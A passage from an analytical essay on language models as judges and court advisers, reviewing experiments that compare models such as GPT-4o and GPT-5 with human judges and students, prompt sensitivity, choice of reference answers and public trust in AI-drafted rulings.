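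Rubrics would help a court adviser in the same way. A rubric could award three points for describing the law correctly, three for estimating the queue under each design and three for explaining how ministers could use their power over renewals. An adviser could earn all nine whichever court it recommended. If the rubric also awards one point for recommending the secure court, the best answer for the quick court scores 9/10 and the best answer for the secure court scores 10/10. Training favours higher-scoring answers, so a sufficiently trained adviser will learn to recommend the secure court nearly every time, even though that item is worth only a tenth of the marks. Without the item, the rubric rewards good analysis but gives the adviser no guidance on which court to choose.

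Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, although they expect AI's abilities in general to keep improving quickly. Advice on courts includes both kinds of task. A developer can check a forecast of next year's queue against the figures a year later and train the adviser on thousands of such forecasts. There is no comparable record of how often judges changed their decisions because they feared for their jobs. An adviser trained on what developers can check would therefore tend to become much better at predicting delay than at recognising pressure on judges. Its precise forecasts could lead a ministry to give shorter queues more weight than anyone had decided they should have.

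## How language models decide cases that call for judgment

Researchers can test how existing models use judgment by giving them a case that human judges have already decided. The best-known experiments of this kind involve standards, unwelcome results and questions on which competent people disagree. An adviser on court reform would face all of these, although the experiments don't concern the organisation of courts.

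### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges acted as appeal judges at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. He argued that the prosecution had to prove he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

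Each judge received one of four versions of the case. An earlier appeal court decision rejected the officer's argument in two versions and accepted it in the other two. The officer was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent didn't bind the judges, but it was legally relevant. The officer's later conduct was supposed to be irrelevant to his guilt, although a judge could perhaps treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended.

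Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave this appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each version 25 times. The trial judgment averaged 164,000 words, too many for the model to read at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The final version of the paper, *Judge AI* (2026), compares the results with those of the judges and of 91 law students who had taken part in a later experiment. The differences it reports imply these shares of decisions upholding the conviction:

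| Precedent | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Supports the defendant | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Supports the defendant | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most over the sympathetic defendant whose argument the precedent rejected. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in every run, while most of the judges overturned it. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a formalist, a judge who follows only legal rules and precedents. The human judges behaved more like realists, whose decisions also reflect their moral views, sympathies or sense of good policy.

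GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than a formalist judge would. When the precedent favoured the defendant, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs. Posner and Saran suspect that it has a general bias towards upholding decisions, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

The figures for the judges are also uncertain. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each percentage is based on about eight people, who had only an hour to decide. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it didn't, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. A hundred runs of one model differ only by chance, so they measure how consistently that model responds and aren't equivalent to a hundred judges.

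No judge, student or run of GPT-4o mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. Judgments used to train a machine would therefore contain no explicit mention of sympathy, even though it apparently influenced the judges. Volokh's proposed test, in which evaluators compare opinions without knowing who wrote them, could miss its influence too.

### Attempts to make the model more like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of bringing GPT-4o closer to the human judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o then mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. The instruction also removed the effect of the precedent, which brought the model's decisions slightly closer to the judges' for the wrong reason. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction,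 it answered 17 or 18 for every version.

Posner and Saran also had GPT-4o read Lon Fuller's 1949 story, in which five judges with different philosophies write conflicting opinions about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the sympathetic officer's conviction and that a third would be unable to decide. But when they told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When judging as a realist, it only added that convicting people who enable war crimes from a distance has good consequences.

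Sympathy affected GPT-4o's answers only when the researchers asked it to judge, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. The legal question was the same, so its assigned role evidently mattered.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on several others, some of which could read the full documents. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the 14 additional tests, 12 gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'.

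At the two settings tested, Gemini 3 Pro probably followed the precedent nearly always, which neither the judges nor the students did. It differed from the judges by an average of about 59 percentage points across the four versions, and from the students by 33. A model that followed the precedent in every run would differ from them by about 58 and 34 points.

GPT-4.1 was the exception. At one temperature it came within seven points of the judges on average, but at another it tended to decide against the precedent and was 25 points away. How closely a model resembles human judges can therefore depend on a setting that has nothing to do with law.

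### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the case, a passenger is severely injured in a car accident and sues the driver, a friend. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the whole amount, but Kansas law at the time would cap it at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

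Klerman and Spamann asked some of the judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule tells courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. They asked others to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where a standard tells courts to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The driver and passenger always lived in one state at the time of the accident, and the accident always happened in another. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the home state as the correct answer under the standard. They also varied which of the two states was the home state and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

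GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, but the other models did less well:

| Decision-maker | Share of expected answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

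An overall score may not show how a decision-maker chooses its answers. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people lived, which was correct in every case under the standard and wrong in every case under the rule, so it got half the cases right.

The judges' 52% also combines results under a rule and a standard. They gave the expected answer in 10 of 13 cases under Wyoming's rule but only 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard, though with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance. They were especially reluctant to apply the cap. Only six of 23 judges chose Kansas law in the South Dakota cases where it was the expected answer.

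Nine of the other 17 mistakenly said that the passenger and the driver lived in different states, which was true only after the accident, when the driver had moved. But Posner and Saran think others may have been trying to do justice. The case file described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and a judge may well have thought it unfair to take away two-thirds of her compensation. Some older models also seemed to avoid the cap. GPT-4o gave 21 unexpected answers of this kind, and in seven of them it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap.

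Some of the unexpected answers may also not have been wrong. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. An official comment says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge applied Kansas law to two people from Nebraska because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. Posner and Saran aren't sure that such a judge was wrong. If the standard allowed either answer, this judge was using the discretion it gave.

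This matters a lot for the comparison because 48 of the 61 judges decided under the standard. In the Wyoming cases, where the right answer is fairly clear, GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence of accuracy, and the judges' 77% is much better than chance. In the South Dakota cases, the score partly measures agreement with the experiment's two designers, whose reading GPT-5 always chose. A court might value that consistency, but it doesn't show that the other reading was wrong.

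### Changing the question

Researchers have found that many language models can reach different results when a question is rephrased, a tendency that would make someone a poor judge.

Some older models sometimes gave different answers to the same legal question, even when its wording didn't change. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each giving the facts, the arguments on both sides and a choice between two parties. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times, with the temperature at 0 to make the answers as predictable as possible. According to Posner and Saran, some models switched between the two parties on up to half of the questions.

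Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal language, which courts often have to establish to interpret a statute or an insurance policy. The researchers wrote questions with two possible answers and asked them in different forms. No model was consistent across the variants. Some gave the same answer to most questions whatever the situation, and their answers correlated at best moderately with people's judgments. Larger models trained to follow instructions correlated better with those judgments, but GPT-4, the most extensively developed model mentioned, could still be inconsistent.

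Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. According to Posner and Saran's summary, his experiments found that models were highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and often disagreed with each other. Choi also objects to treating repeated runs as separate participants. Posner and Saran accept this, but say they wanted to measure a model's average response, not simulate 200 different judges.

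Sensitivity to wording would threaten judicial independence as well as accuracy. If a small change in phrasing could change who wins, the official who wrote the court's standard prompt would have some influence over every case. A judge could also try several phrasings and report only the one that supported the result they wanted.

These problems may be less severe in newer models. When Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that the details of the case were deliberate, it again gave the expected answer every time. But the accident case came with full legal materials and, at least under the rule, a fairly clear answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions. A model could answer the first kind of case consistently and still give varying answers to the second. Consistency also isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer every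 time.

### Using people as the reference answer

Researchers need something to compare a model's judgment with before they can say it judged well. For a question of ordinary meaning, they could ask people. In 2024 the US appeal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline, the kind of question that might decide whether an insurance policy covered an accident. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this use of a model assumes that the question has one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption. But if half the public would call installing the trampoline landscaping and half wouldn't, the question has no single correct answer, however capable the model is.

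A survey could at least reveal such a split. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether models can predict how ordinary people judge what is reasonable. Judges who claim to know this face accusations of relying on elite intuitions, and surveys cost more than most litigants can pay. A model that predicted the answers accurately would help people who can't afford a survey. If the legal standard really is what ordinary people think, agreement with them is the goal itself and not a proxy for it. A court that has to protect an unpopular defendant from the public can't use agreement with the public as its test.

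When the goal is to judge well, human answers are a less reliable reference. A marking experiment with Thai bar-exam essays shows how the choice of reference can favour one side of a disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers. Where the marking regulations prescribed how to treat both aspects of an answer, all 29 graders met the study's standard for agreement. Where the regulations gave no rule for one aspect, the examiners split two to one over whether an answer that left out the decisive legal citation should lose a few marks within its grade band or move to a different band. According to the study, both readings are coherent.

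Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the range that the majority reading implied. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the minority reading, and it didn't follow that reading consistently. So an exam board that chose its model by agreement with the three examiners would also be choosing the majority's interpretation of the regulations. The board might be happy with that interpretation, but it couldn't tell from the agreement score that it had chosen one.

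Taking an average has a similar drawback. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The paper measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging the limits of that benchmark. Suppose three judges would impose four, five and twelve years. A model that imposed seven years would match the average exactly, although no judge had chosen that sentence. If the first two judges gave more weight to rehabilitation and the third to punishment, seven years might not reflect any judge's view of how to balance the two.

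### Better judges or worse ones?

Posner and Saran disagree with the many readers of *Judge AI* who concluded that GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans because it ignored something the law told it to ignore. Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like the law students, so anyone who thinks it judged better must also think that students judge better than federal judges. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

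Most people would say no, but that doesn't show who decided the war-crimes appeal correctly. Experience may help judges manage a trial, assess a witness or foresee a ruling's effects, and still leave them more open to sympathy than students are. The argument also depends on the resemblance extending beyond the features the experiment varied, but students, for example, mentioned policy in 63% of their written reasons and GPT-4o never did.

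Posner and Saran also argue more broadly that laws are incomplete and that following them strictly sometimes leads to absurd or unjust results. Judges can avoid such results by departing from the law, which helps keep public confidence in the legal system. Posner and Saran say this incompleteness is why judicial independence is necessary. That is one good reason for it, but even a judge with no discretion over the law needs protection from officials who want a false finding of fact.

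If they are right, some of the judges' apparent errors were good judgment. But the experiments can't separate good departures from the law from bad ones. A judge departs from the law by overturning a conviction because the defendant later regretted the war, or by refusing to cap an injured woman's damages, and one could reasonably condemn the first decision and approve of the second. Posner and Saran accept that there is no objective standard for deciding whether GPT-4o or the judges did better. They suggest a limited role for AI in low-stakes disputes where people agree that a rule should be applied mechanically, with human judges able to review the results.

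*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) is more favourable, promoting automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. Arbitration, a private alternative to court, suits this argument because two companies can agree in advance to accept a machine's decisions. They may care more about a quick and predictable answer than about the best one. Agreeing in advance also gives the loser a reason to accept the result. That reason is much weaker for an employee whose contract requires arbitration, and it doesn't apply to a criminal defendant, who has made no such agreement.

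People may care who wrote a judgment even when its content is the same. Avery reviews his own experiment, in which participants read a ruling about the use of a public park. The text was the same in every condition, but the judges had either worked alone, used AI for research, or approved a ruling that AI had researched and drafted. Participants gave the AI-drafted ruling significantly less moral authority and thought it less able to influence people's moral beliefs. Using AI only for research also lowered these ratings, but by less. Parallel experiments with statutes had similar results.

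Avery considers the objection that courts already use AI without measurable loss of public trust. He replies that it is early and that the public doesn't see many of these uses. Both points are fair, but the effect might still fade as people get used to AI. The experiment also measured how much authority people felt a ruling had, which can differ from how much it deserves. But the experiment indicates that a model could match a judge's text perfectly and still lack some of the acceptance a court relies on.

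### A test of independence against access

None of these experiments asked a model to weigh judicial independence against access to justice, and no published study appears to have done so. A test would need pairs of court systems that differ only in how secure judges are in office and how long people wait, with the wait changing in small steps until the model switches its choice. Researchers would have to repeat each pair in different wordings and orders, because a switching point that moved with the phrasing would reveal little about how the model weighs the two values. They would also need answers from judges, litigants and officials in several countries, and would have to report the full range instead of treating the average as correct. The results could show whose balance the model's choices resemble and how consistently it applies that balance, but not whether the balance is right.
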